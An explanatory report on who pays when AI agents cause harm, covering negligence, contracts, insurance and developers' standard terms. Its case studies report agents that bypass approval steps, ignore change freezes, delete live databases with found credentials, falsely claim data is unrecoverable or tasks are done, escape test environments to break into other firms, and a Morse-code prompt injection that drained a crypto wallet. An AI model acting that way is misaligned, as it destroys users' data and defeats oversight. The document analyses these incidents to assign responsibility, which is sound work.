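# Who pays when an AI agent causes harm: how risk is split between model developers and the firms that build on their models

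## The parties, the losses and the three ways a loss is assigned

An AI agent is a software system that takes actions, such as sending payments or changing files, with little or no human approval of each step. Most firms that build agents do not train the language model inside them. They pay another firm for access to a model, or download one, and build on it. When such an agent sends money to the wrong account or wipes a database, at least two firms were involved, and each can blame the other. The agent cannot owe money. Under English law, an AI system lacks the legal personality that a company has, according to the law firm Clyde & Co's commentary *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026). Some person or company therefore has to bear the cost, and which one depends on liability law, on the contracts between the firms and on their insurance.

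### From developer to outsider

An agent that manages rented flats, for example, might read tenants' messages about repairs, book plumbers, pay their invoices, set the heating in empty flats and write the advertisement when a flat comes free.

The developer is the firm that trains the underlying model and sells access to it or releases its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The integrator, here a small software company, builds the agent on that model. It writes the agent's standing instructions, connects it to bank accounts and thermostats, and decides which steps need a person's approval. The client is the property manager who buys the agent. A shopkeeper on the ground floor, who has no contract with the developer or the integrator, is an outsider. The integrator has one contract with the developer and another with the client, but the developer and the client usually have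 no contract with each other.

Real chains are often longer. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and a working group of lawyers, also counts the firms that supply the agent's tools and the platforms for building it. Srinivasan (2026) argues that the usual picture of one developer, one deployer and one user already fails for systems that combine agents from several providers. ("Deployer" is a slippery word in this literature. It can mean the integrator, the client, or a firm that is both.)

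The chain can also be shorter. An integrator that builds an agent for its own use has no client, so it bears the losses that would have fallen on a customer, and the only contract that matters is the one with the developer. A developer that sells a finished agent is its own integrator, so the customer contracts directly with it and no firm in between can absorb a claim or pass it on.

The split is hard to get right because knowledge and control lie with different parties. The developer shapes how the model behaves but sees little of how it is used. IMDA's group found that firms further down the chain know more about the use but can do less about the model. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that some risks arise only once a model is built into a particular agent with particular tools, and that the model's developer could not have fully anticipated them. According to *Regulating autonomous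 and agentic AI* (2026), users best understand what is at stake if the system fails, but may know nothing of the weaknesses that firms further up the chain have already found.

### What access adds

When a model only produces text, a person reads the draft and decides whether to send it. An agent takes that last step itself, using access that someone gave it. IMDA's group treats the range of tools an agent can use as the main factor in how much harm it can do. The agent in the example can cause a pipe to freeze only if someone has connected it to the heating. The integrator or the client normally makes that connection, so the developer can argue that whoever made it should pay for the damage.

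An agent with no human in the loop may also take several consequential actions before anyone notices, according to earlier work by Chan and colleagues cited in *Operational Agency* (2026), an article on tracing blame in AI systems. Requiring approval helps but is not always enough. One member of the Singapore group described an agent that had fixed a bug and needed the change authorised by the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone. The agent bypassed the approval step and released the fix.

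Some of an agent's actions also cannot be undone. A deleted database, for example, may be unrecoverable. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses that buy agents, lists such deletions among the losses to expect, along with mispriced products and wrongly authorised payments. It also notes that many technology contracts were written when software was passive, and that many AI suppliers tell customers in their terms not to rely on the output. That advice is reasonable for a draft, which a person can check before using it, but it nearly defeats the purpose of an agent, because the customer is paying for it to act without a person checking.

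### Four kinds of loss

Whoever suffers a loss bears it unless some other rule shifts it to someone else. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, calls this the most basic and most often overlooked rule of liability. Whether a loss shifts depends heavily on what kind of loss it is.

The simplest kind of loss is the integrator's own. Suppose the agent deletes the integrator's booking records while tidying its servers. The integrator's contract with the developer will largely settle whether it gets anything back. Herbosch sees some sense in letting the integrator bear such a loss, since a firm that chose to rely on an agent can also choose to rely on it less, and will take more care if it pays for its own mistakes. But that reasoning holds only if the firm knew the risks, and a developer that cannot fully predict its system cannot fully describe them. Herbosch therefore concludes that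 developers should carry some liability even towards firms that adopted the agent by choice, reduced where those firms were careless.

A client's financial loss is different because the client bought from the integrator and usually has no contract with the developer. If the agent pays the same plumber ten times and the plumber goes bankrupt, the property manager has lost money, but nobody is hurt and nothing is broken. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, which *The Economic Loss Rule* (Farnsworth, 2016) defines as "a loss of money and nothing else". Such losses can be very large. Clyde & Co gives the hypothetical example of a retailer that loses millions in sales because its AI system underestimates Christmas demand for a popular product.

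American courts often limit people with purely financial losses to claims under their contracts. Farnsworth, who was responsible for drafting the American Law Institute's restatement of the subject, gives the example of a toaster. If it explodes, anyone it injures can sue the seller, even without a contract, but if it merely fails to toast, the buyer must rely on contract law. The rules differ because people who can protect themselves by contract should generally be held to what they agreed, and because a single careless act can cost an indefinite number of strangers money. Farnsworth warns against treating this as a blanket ban on negligence claims for financial loss, since clients regularly recover such losses from negligent lawyers and accountants. The property manager's best chance of recovering its loss is still its contract with the integrator.

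That contract may well exclude consequential loss, which is loss that follows indirectly from a failure, such as the fees the property manager loses when flat owners hear about the ten payments and leave. Adams on Contract Drafting's *Consequential Damages* (2022) reports that most clauses limiting liability contain this exclusion and that the term is confusing. Some lost profit can count as direct loss, which the exclusion doesn't cover. The National Law Review gives the example of a buyer's lost profit on reselling goods that never arrived. The same lost fee can be both consequential loss and pure economic loss, but the first term is used to limit what one party to a contract can claim from the other, while the second mostly matters when someone sues outside a contract.

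An outsider is in a much stronger position when the harm is injury or property damage. In January the agent turns off the heating in an empty flat, a pipe freezes and bursts, and the water ruins the shopkeeper's stock. One route to compensation is negligence, liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The shopkeeper might argue that the integrator should have tested what the agent does in a frost. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a briefing for the US Congress, says a claimant must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the claimant a kind of injury the law recognises.

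A loss can also be assigned through product liability, which makes the maker or seller of a defective product pay for the harm it causes, in some cases without proof of carelessness. Someone burned by an exploding toaster, for example, need only show that the toaster was defective when sold and that the defect caused the burn. Legal systems differ on whether an AI agent counts as a product.

Herbosch thinks the case for making developers and integrators pay is strongest when the victim is an outsider, who never chose the agent and often could not have known it was there. An outsider who loses only money is in a much weaker position. In Farnsworth's example, a trucker destroys the bridge leading to a restaurant, and the restaurant generally cannot recover from the trucker for the customers it loses. Similarly, if a café next to the flooded shop is undamaged but loses its customers while the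 street is closed, it has no contract to claim under and probably no claim in negligence.

The last kind is infringement of intellectual property. The agent illustrates an advertisement with an unlicensed photograph, and the photographer sues. The photographer is an outsider whose loss is purely financial, but copyright law gives the owner a claim of its own, so the photographer does not face the café's obstacles.

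Suppliers' contracts also treat this kind of loss separately, because it is the one suppliers most readily indemnify. An indemnity is a promise to defend another party against certain claims and pay what they cost. If the developer has given one for copyright claims, it hires the lawyers and pays the settlement when the photographer sues the integrator. The promise to defend is broader than the promise to pay, since it applies even to a claim without merit, as Thomson Reuters' *Indemnification clauses in commercial contracts* explains. Clifford Chance found that standard indemnities, where they exist, tend to cover only intellectual property, and with heavy conditions. An integrator may therefore have the developer's help with a copyright claim over a photograph but not with a claim over a flooded shop.

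### Law first, then contract, then insurance

Liability law comes first because it decides whom the shopkeeper can sue: the property manager, the integrator or the developer. The shopkeeper may not be able to sue all three. The Singapore group doubted that even the firm best placed to prevent the harm would always be close enough to a stranger to owe a duty of care, since that could mean owing one to the whole world.

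Contracts between the firms do not settle this first question. A contract ordinarily binds only the parties to it, and only they can enforce it, a principle lawyers call privity. If the integrator has agreed with the developer to take responsibility for everything the agent does, the shopkeeper can still sue the developer, though the agreement may let the developer recover what it pays from the integrator. Privity also means that the shopkeeper generally cannot enforce a promise the developer made to the integrator.

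For a victim inside the chain, the contract comes first. According to Clyde & Co, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a July 2026 statement on how existing English law applies, treats contract as the starting point for most AI disputes and negligence as the main fallback. The draft went further and suggested that cases needing a negligence analysis may be rare in practice, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft Legal Statement*. That is plausible for commercial disputes, where the party that suffers the loss has usually signed a contract, but the shopkeeper has no contract to rely on.

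Once somebody has paid the victim, contracts move the cost between the firms. Recourse is the right of a party that has paid to recover all or part of the sum from another responsible party. For example, an integrator that has compensated the shopkeeper uses recourse when it asks the developer to contribute because the model did not follow a clear instruction. Recourse can also rest on liability law. IMDA's group considered a scheme in which one designated firm would pay the victim at once and then recover from the others, but worried that the recovery would take a long time because dividing the blame requires complex technical evidence.

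A liability cap, which is a ceiling on what one party can owe the other, often limits recourse under a contract. Clifford Chance describes caps set at the fees the customer has paid. If the integrator has paid the developer $20,000 in fees under such a cap, and has paid $300,000 for the shopkeeper's stock and the repairs, it can recover at most $20,000 and must bear the other $280,000 itself. The terms depend on bargaining power, and IMDA's group expected stronger firms to keep shifting liability to firms further down the chain whatever rule the law adopts. A law that lets victims sue developers may therefore change who pays first but leave the final loss with the same firm.

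Insurance then pays part of what remains with each firm. According to Clyde & Co, AI losses are likely to affect general liability, professional indemnity, product liability, cyber and technology errors-and-omissions policies (the last covers failures in technology services). How much of the $280,000 the integrator recovers depends on the policy's limit, the share the integrator agreed to bear itself, and any exclusion, which removes a kind of loss from cover. For example, a policy that excluded harm from AI systems might pay nothing for the flood.

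The insurer may well pay first, long before anyone has settled who was at fault. It can then usually take over its customer's right of recourse and pursue the other firms itself. It generally gets no better rights than the customer had, so if the integrator agreed to a $20,000 cap, the same cap normally applies to its insurer.

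## Establishing what failed: the model, the integration or the instruction

Before anyone can argue about who should pay for the flooded shop, somebody has to find out why the agent turned off the heating. The model may have failed to follow a clear instruction to keep every flat above eight degrees. The integrator may never have written that instruction, or may have let the agent switch off boilers without anyone's approval. The thermostat company's software may have reported the wrong temperature. A message that appeared to come from a tenant may have contained commands meant for the agent, an attack called prompt injection. Or the agent may have followed the property manager's instruction to stop heating empty flats.

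### The evidence and who holds it

| Possible cause | Evidence that bears on it | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's behaviour | Exact model version, everything the model received, repeat runs, records of known faults | Developer for the version and known faults, integrator for the inputs |
| The integrator's permissions and safeguards | Standing instructions, tool list, access settings and approval rules on the day | Integrator, or the client if it chose the settings |
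| A connected tool | The tool's own log of requests, its documentation, the access each password gave | Tool supplier |
| A hostile input | The message, file or web page as it reached the agent | Integrator, or the service that carried the message |
| The user's instruction | The full conversation, including earlier warnings and approvals | Integrator and client |

The integrator usually has the most useful record, a chronological log of what the agent received and did. The developer may keep copies of requests to its service, but it has none if the integrator downloaded the weights and runs the model itself. The shopkeeper has no records. IMDA's group warned that cost, time or trade secrecy may make it impractical to establish the full facts. Some members thought a claimant could almost never pinpoint what went wrong inside a trained model. An expert can read ordinary software line by line,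 but a model's behaviour also depends on its training data, and nobody can say definitively how much data would have been enough. Others replied that problems of proof are not new and that courts can adapt to them case by case.

The closest an investigator can get to an experiment is to give the same model version the same inputs repeatedly, in a copy of the system where nothing real can break, and count how often the agent turns off the heating. One run proves little, because the same input can lead to different actions. Suppose the agent turns off the heating in 30 runs out of 200, and adding one sentence about frost to its instructions brings that down to zero. The integrator then has to explain why it left the sentence out. If the instructions already included the sentence and the agent ignored it 30 times, the result counts more heavily against the developer, though it also counts against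 an integrator that gave such an agent unsupervised control of the heating. These tests require the original model version, which the developer may have withdrawn by then.

The agent's own explanation is much weaker evidence, even when it sounds frank. IMDA's paper points out that a model generates explanations like any other output, and they may not match the process that led to the action.

A claimant does not always need a complete explanation of what failed. In negligence, as IMDA's group noted, it is generally enough that the defendant could foresee the type of harm, even if nobody could foresee how it would come about. A firm that lets an agent control heating in January can foresee a burst pipe without foreseeing the unusual series of steps that leads to one. The claimant still has to show whose carelessness caused the harm.

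### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an app with Replit, whose agent writes software from plain-language requests. Replit was the integrator and SaaStr its client. According to The Stack, the agent ran on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. After nine days the agent deleted the app's live database, which held 1,206 records on executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes and, by SaaStr's account, given eleven warnings in capital letters.

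An instruction file also told the agent to make no changes without permission, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. The agent ran a database command anyway after the database appeared empty. It then told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data, but he recovered it. Lemkin later told Fortune (2025) that, knowing what he knew by then, he would have challenged the agent's claim.

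In its own account, SaaStr puts most weight on Replit's decision to use one database for both testing and live customer data, though the model also ignored plain instructions. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced that Replit would automatically separate test and live databases. TechTarget reported that Masad also said the agent had lacked access to the proper internal documents, which may explain the false statement about recovery. The client may also bear some responsibility. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory guide described how to restore an earlier version, and that Lemkin had not published the exact prompts or the full sequence of events.

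On this evidence, the integration was the decisive failure. If testing and live data had been in separate databases, the live data would have survived whatever the model did in testing. The model also failed by ignoring a freeze, and SaaStr doubted that Replit's fixes would enforce one. It is slightly uncertain which model was involved, though Replit's records should settle that. heise online reported that Lemkin's agent was apparently running on Sonnet 4 instead of Opus 4 by then, for reasons of cost and performance.

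Lemkin estimated the lasting loss at about 100 hours of work. The project had also run up $607 in extra usage charges, according to CPO Magazine. Masad promised a refund "for the trouble" and an investigation, NDTV reported. Neither the size of the refund nor any payment by Anthropic is publicly known. A refund of Replit's fees would cover only a small part of the value of the founder's lost time.

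The second case involved four companies. PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings and payments, and it kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was using Anysphere's coding agent, Cursor, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. The agent was working on a test copy of the system when it ran into mismatched login details. Crane wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that it searched an unrelated file, found a token (a password for software) and used it to delete the storage that held the live data, which took nine seconds.

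Several things had to go wrong for that to happen:

- The model treated deletion as a reasonable way to fix a login problem.
- Cursor's advertised protection against destructive commands did not stop the agent.
- PocketOS had left a token with full powers in a file the agent could read.
- Railway's system carried out the deletion at once, although the same action on its website had a 48-hour delay.

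The data would probably have survived if any one of these factors had been absent. The loss therefore had at least four causes, each traceable to a different firm.

The firms disagreed about the token. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed but conceded that the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a fully powered token. In the same statement, Cooper acknowledged that the older route the agent had used lacked the delay. Some social media users blamed PocketOS for giving the agent too much access. Information Age reported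 Crane's answer: "Didn't give it access, it found it." This defence is weaker than it sounds, because an agent with access to a file also has access to any password in it. But Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete databases.

Crane gave great weight to the agent's written "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed. The log of the deletion command is better evidence because it shows what the agent did and which token it used. Crane deferred the question of Anthropic's responsibility.

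The deletion happened on a Friday. On Saturday morning customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the data on Sunday, within 30 minutes of Cooper and Crane making contact, according to Leib. Crane had contacted lawyers, but no payment by Anysphere, Anthropic or Railway is publicly known. The rental firms presumably had contracts with PocketOS but none with the makers of the agent or the model, and their losses were purely financial. Their obvious claim was against PocketOS, a small business that the deletion had also harmed.

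Such cases are not rare. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved, though Cyera sells tools for controlling agents and so benefits from a high count. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes another case of excessive access, in which an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished television season.

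### When the developer runs the agent

If one firm both trains the model and operates the agent, most of this argument disappears. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. According to *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face* (Farrell, 2026), they reached the internet through an unknown security flaw in OpenAI's systems, stole login details and used further flaws to enter Hugging Face's servers. An investigator could still ask whether the model or the test environment was more to blame, but the answer wouldn't change who pays, because both belonged to OpenAI. The same applies to the four break-ins during tests that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026, and to an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian Medicare portal in June.

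Even when it is clear who caused the harm, the victim may not be compensated. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) observes that when a lab's test agents break into another company, the hacked company pays for the cleanup. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The state wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and impose financial penalties, which is different from reimbursing Hugging Face. OpenAI responded that California had singled it out for a problem that other large AI firms share.

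Customers can also buy an agent directly from the developer. On November 4, 2026, Anthropic's Claude deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor who had asked it to renumber some pages. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that Baude got the files back only because Dropbox, a file-storage service, had kept earlier versions. No integrator was involved, which left open whether Baude's instruction or the access he had given Claude contributed to the loss.

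Cross also describes a less straightforward case from September, in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds despite instructions to change only a test copy. A Windows feature that links one folder to another led the agent to misjudge where the test copy ended. The user could blame Anthropic because the agent didn't check this, and Anthropic could blame how the user had arranged the folders. Using a single supplier avoids disputes between developer and integrator, but the supplier and its customer can still disagree about who is at fault.

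### What a laboratory could see

Public accounts of commercial incidents come mostly from people with something to lose. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues set up six agents themselves, so they could examine the conversations, settings and machines. The agents used OpenClaw, free software that connects a model to tools, messages and a long-term memory. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights anyone can download, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. All six had email accounts and could run any command on their own isolated machines. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. The study presents eleven cases, including leaks of private data and destructive commands.

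In one case, a researcher asked an agent named Ash, which belonged to someone else, to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After the researcher kept pressing and twice approved a drastic alternative, Ash wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the message on the email provider's website. The researcher had approved the reset, the owner had left out a basic tool and let the agent take orders from a stranger, and the model had chosen an extreme step and then given a false report. Even with nearly all the evidence available, Shapira and colleagues did not settle who was responsible.

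Shapira and colleagues found several cases in which an agent reported a task as complete although the state of the system contradicted the report. An investigator who relied on the agent's messages would have wrongly concluded that Ash had deleted the email, so the mailbox was the better source of evidence.

Another agent, Jarvis, refused when a researcher asked directly for a Social Security number in an email. When the researcher asked for the whole email instead, Jarvis forwarded it, including the number and bank details. An investigator who reran the test with a paraphrase of the original request could easily get a refusal and wrongly clear the model, so investigators need the exact wording. These agents could also rewrite their own instruction files, so the file an investigator finds after an incident may differ from the one in force when it happened. The investigator would need a dated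 copy to establish which instructions the agent had at the time.

The study has limits as evidence about blame. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that serious failures were possible and did not measure how often they occur. The two models also served different owners on different servers, so comparing their failures would not isolate the effect of the model. The agents had fewer restrictions than a careful integrator would impose, so it is hard to say how many failures ordinary safeguards would have prevented.

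### Agents from several suppliers

It is even harder to tell what failed when one firm's agent acts on the output of another's. In May 2026 an attacker posted a message in Morse code on the social network X. Grok, the chatbot built into X, reportedly translated it into English in a public reply that tagged Bankrbot, a separate agent that can move cryptocurrency. Bankrbot then transferred 3 billion DRB tokens from a wallet linked to Grok. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values them at $150,000 to $200,000.

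The attacker is plainly at fault, but victims often cannot find an attacker or make one pay. It is less clear how to divide fault between the two suppliers. Grok's supplier can argue that Grok only translated a message, and Bankrbot's can argue that its agent received what looked like an order from the wallet's owner. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* suggests that an earlier step had widened the wallet's transfer privileges in Bankrbot's system, and that the danger lay in what happened after Grok produced the text. That points towards Bankrbot's safeguards, because translating Morse code is harmless until another system treats the translation as permission to spend money. But the attacker's post had disappeared, so CryptoSlate could not examine it. No compensation payment is publicly known.

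Srinivasan, writing on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, describes systems in which a coordinating agent splits up a task and picks other companies' agents to do the parts. No human chooses the combination, and the firm using the system may not know which agents worked on its behalf. If a property manager's agent used one agent to read the weather forecast and another to set the thermostats, and a pipe froze, the cause might be a miscommunication between the two even though neither malfunctioned on its own. A court can divide blame among several firms only if it can tell what each contributed. Srinivasan argues that this is nearly impossible without a record of what passed between the agents, and that most such systems do not keep one.

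Srinivasan proposes mandatory traceability as a remedy. Every time one agent hands work to another, the system would have to record which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which firm built it. A common identity standard would tie each agent to a firm, since even a perfect log is of little use if nobody knows who made "Agent C". In the Grok case, such a log would have preserved the attacker's message as Grok received it and the text that Bankrbot acted on. It would not have shown why either model responded as it did or how much each supplier should pay.

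Srinivasan does not discuss what this would cost. The technical part may be fairly cheap for firms that already monitor their agents, because the OpenTelemetry project has published common formats for recording agents' actions. The contents of the logs are a bigger problem. If an agent like Jarvis passes on an email with a Social Security number, the log holds another copy for someone to steal. An integrator's standing instructions, which may be a valuable trade secret, could end up in records that a rival's lawyers demand to see. A small integrator would also have to store and protect the logs for as long as someone might sue. Because every log is potential evidence against the firm that keeps it, firms with a free choice may record as little as possible, which is the best reason to make logging compulsory.

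Logs would still leave some cases unresolved, so Srinivasan wants legislators to decide in advance how firms should share the loss. One option is to presume that the firm behind the coordinating agent, often an integrator, bears primary responsibility unless it proves otherwise. That firm would then have a strong reason to keep good records, because without them it would struggle to shift any of the loss to the other suppliers.

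## Reading the developer's standard contract

Suppose repeated tests in the case of the flooded shop show that the model often ignored the integrator's instruction to keep every flat above eight degrees. The integrator has already paid $300,000 for the stock and the repairs, and it wants the developer to contribute. Its chances of recovering any of that money depend first on the developer's standard contract, which it probably accepted by clicking a button.

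The developer's standard contract is easiest to follow in this order: who is responsible for the model's output, what the developer promised about that output, which losses neither side can claim, how much either side can owe, and who must defend whom when an outsider sues. An integrator that goes straight to the liability cap, because it looks like a sum of money, will overestimate what it can recover.

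### Which text applies

OpenAI's two main documents are the Services Agreement and the Service Terms. The Services Agreement is the general contract for business customers, while the Service Terms add rules for particular products and override the Services Agreement where the two conflict. According to *New OpenAI Services Agreement* (2025), a post on the company's developer forum, the Services Agreement took effect on May 31, 2025. OpenAI has since revised it. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that archives companies' terms and compares versions, dates the current text to December 1, 2025, with effect from January 1, 2026. The extracts of the current text that ConductAtlas has published, including those on excluded losses, match the May 2025 wording.

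Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* have no version date and incorporate several other documents, including a usage policy. Anthropic can change the terms on thirty days' notice, but the changes do not apply retroactively. The version in force when the harm occurred is therefore the one that applies, so an integrator should keep dated copies of everything it accepts.

### Responsibility for what the agent does

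Section 14 of OpenAI's *Service terms* (version of November 13, 2026) covers agents. The customer decides what access, authority and instructions an agent gets, and is responsible for the actions it takes. The customer must also supervise the agent to a degree that suits the task and its possible consequences, which includes setting limits and reviewing what the agent does. A separate paragraph on payments makes the customer responsible for every transaction and requires it to monitor its accounts and promptly raise errors with its bank or payment provider.

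Section 14 covers "dots and related agentic features", which are agents that OpenAI itself supplies. An integrator that only sends requests to the model and built the rest of the agent itself could argue that the section doesn't apply to it. Winning that argument would gain it little, because OpenAI's May 2025 Services Agreement makes the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for everything that happens under its account, including what people do through the customer's own application.

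Anthropic's commercial terms have no equivalent section on agents. Anthropic relies instead on section D.3, which leaves the customer to judge, before using outputs, whether they suit the customer's purpose and where a person should review them.

The word "output" fits an agent's actions as well as essays and emails. To act, the model returns a short piece of structured text that names a tool and some settings, such as the heating controller, flat 12 and "off". The integrator's software reads that text and sends the command. Anthropic defines outputs as the responses its services generate, so the request to turn off the heating is an output, and the integrator used it by carrying it out. Under D.3, the integrator should have evaluated it first. Since nobody can read every request from an agent that runs day and night, the evaluation has to be built into the software, for example as a rule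 that blocks any command to switch off a boiler when the forecast is below zero. Without some rule of that kind, the integrator will struggle to argue that it met this obligation.

### What the developer promises

A warranty is a promise about what the customer is getting, and breaking it gives the customer a claim. In the May 2025 text, OpenAI gives a performance warranty that its services will "conform in all material respects with the Documentation", provided the customer uses them as the contract requires. It provides everything else "as is".

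How much this warranty protects an integrator depends on what the documentation promises. The documentation might describe a setting that forces every tool request into a fixed format. If the model sends a malformed request anyway and the thermostat reads it as "off", the integrator can point to a specific broken promise. The integrator has a weaker claim if the documentation only describes the model as good at following instructions, because the developer will argue, plausibly, that a model that ignores an instruction in 30 out of 200 runs still fits that description. Because developers often rewrite their documentation, an integrator that wants to rely on this warranty should save a copy with the contract.

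Anthropic promises less, warranting that it has the authority to enter the contract and that doing so breaks none of its own corporate rules. It gives no warranty about how its models behave, and it expressly disclaims any warranty that outputs are accurate, complete or error-free. An integrator whose agent ignored the eight-degree instruction may therefore have excellent evidence that the model failed but no breach of warranty to claim.

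Both developers make firmer commitments about data. OpenAI commits to a set of security measures, and each developer agrees to keep its customers' information confidential. A breach of these commitments would be easier to show, but an agent can flood a shop without breaching them. OpenAI accepts no liability for beta services, so firms have reason to check whether a feature is in beta before connecting it to a boiler.

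### Losses that neither side can claim

Even if the integrator proves a breach, it can recover only the kinds of loss the contract doesn't exclude. Both developers exclude indirect and consequential losses and list lost profits among the exclusions.

OpenAI's May 2025 text mentions only lost profits by name. Anthropic's list also includes lost revenue, business, contracts, goodwill, production, anticipated savings and data, and the cost of buying substitute goods or services. The mention of data is important for agents because lost data was the main damage when the Replit and Cursor agents, both running on Anthropic's models, deleted live databases.

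Anthropic's clause may not remove every claim for lost data, because its wording supports two readings. The clause excludes consequential and similar losses "including" a list of items, one of which is data. An integrator can argue that the list only gives examples of consequential losses, so it can still claim for data that the breach destroyed directly. Anthropic can argue that the clause names data in order to exclude all claims for its loss.

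The $300,000 raises a similar difficulty because the integrator had to pay it to compensate someone else for stock lost in the flood, and the developer can call that an indirect loss. If an arbitrator agrees, the claim fails before the cap is considered.

OpenAI's exclusion doesn't apply in a few situations, including when OpenAI commits gross negligence (roughly, carelessness far worse than an ordinary mistake) or wilful misconduct, when it breaks its security commitments, and when either side breaches confidentiality. It also doesn't apply when the customer breaches the restrictions on use, which prohibit acts ranging from breaking the law to getting around safety measures. An integrator that breaches them can owe OpenAI for consequential losses too.

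### The cap

Both developers cap each side's liability at the fees the customer paid over twelve months. OpenAI counts the twelve months immediately before the event that caused the liability. Anthropic counts "the previous 12 months" without specifying the date to count back from, which could matter if the integrator's spending grew quickly or it stopped using the service after the flood.

The exceptions to these limits differ more. OpenAI's cap does not apply to gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities or the customer's duty to pay its bills. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) quotes the same exceptions from the January 2026 text. Anthropic's limits exclude only indemnities, but they apply only as far as the law permits, and some laws override such terms.

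The gross negligence exception gives OpenAI's customers a significant advantage in principle, because it removes both the liability cap and the exclusion of lost profits. But to use it, an integrator would need something like proof that OpenAI knew a model tended to wipe databases and released it without a warning, and OpenAI holds the records that might show this. Releasing a model that ignores some instructions, as every current model does to some extent, would be very unlikely to count as gross negligence.

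Tying the cap to fees also means that an integrator with more at stake can have a lower cap. An agent that approves invoices may make few calls to the model, and so cost $3,000 a year in fees, while it pays out $5 million. An agent that summarises long documents could cost a hundred times as much, even though it can hardly hurt anyone. If an agent goes wrong in its second month, the integrator's cap is about one month's fees. And when a developer cuts its prices, the cap falls too, although the agent can do as much harm as before.

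The May 2025 text allows a customer to pay a reseller, but it bases the liability cap on what the customer paid "to OpenAI". Read literally, this could mean a cap of zero for an integrator that buys through a reseller. Such an integrator should have the order form state that its payments to the reseller count when calculating the cap.

### Why a cap is not a promise to pay

With $20,000 in fees and a $300,000 loss, the developer would owe at most $20,000. To collect any of it, the integrator has to show that the developer broke a term of the contract, that this breach caused the flood, and that the $300,000 is a kind of loss the contract doesn't exclude. Under Anthropic's terms, the integrator probably can't show a breach, because no warranty covers the model's behaviour. Under OpenAI's terms, it would need to find a sentence in the documentation that the model's behaviour contradicted.

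The integrator could instead sue for negligence, which does not require a broken promise. But Anthropic's limits also apply to negligence and strict product liability, so changing the legal basis of the claim would not by itself raise the cap on damages or make the excluded losses recoverable.

The integrator would also have to pay for the dispute. Both developers require arbitration, a private procedure that replaces a court case. Anthropic's takes place before a single arbitrator in San Francisco, or in Dublin for customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. The integrator would need a lawyer, and an expert to explain what 200 test runs prove about a model neither of them can look inside, which could easily cost more than $20,000. Anthropic's terms also rule out class actions, so a hundred integrators hit by the same fault could not share the expense that way. A small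 integrator can reasonably expect to recover nothing under the standard terms.

Tracing the cause of the harm matters less between the developer and the integrator than one might expect, because the responsibility clauses make no exception for harm that began with a fault in the model. The integrator bears the loss whether the model or the integration failed, unless the evidence shows a breach of warranty or conduct as bad as gross negligence.

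### Indemnities for intellectual property

By contrast, an integrator relying on the developer's indemnity has to show that the claim is of a kind the developer agreed to cover. If a photographer sues the integrator over a picture the agent used, for example, the integrator doesn't have to prove that the developer did anything wrong.

Both developers cover claims that their services or outputs infringe someone's intellectual property. Anthropic expressly includes its training data but limits the promise to paid use. Neither applies its liability cap to these claims. In the May 2025 text, OpenAI also promises not to materially reduce the protection for outputs without the customer's written agreement, which is unusual in terms that it can otherwise revise.

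For its part, the integrator must notify the developer promptly of any claim, cooperate, and let the developer run the defence. Under Anthropic's terms, the integrator can lose its protection if it gives notice late and the delay materially harms the defence.

The exclusions matter more for agents than for chatbots. Consider three ways in which the disputed picture could have got into the advertisement:

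- The property manager uploaded it, and the agent reused it.
- A search tool from another company found it on the web.
- The model generated it, and it closely resembles the photographer's work.

Neither developer would cover the upload, because both exclude claims that arise from the customer's own material. They wouldn't cover the search result either, because that picture came from another company. Of the three, these indemnities are meant to cover only the generated picture.

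Suppose the agent then posts that picture on a letting website. OpenAI's Service Terms withdraw the output indemnity where someone used the output together with another company's products or services. The letting website is such a service, so the exclusion, read literally, applies even though the website had nothing to do with the resemblance. Anthropic's exclusion for combinations applies only "to the extent" that the claim arises from the combination. Posting the picture did not make it resemble the photographer's, so Anthropic's indemnity should still apply.

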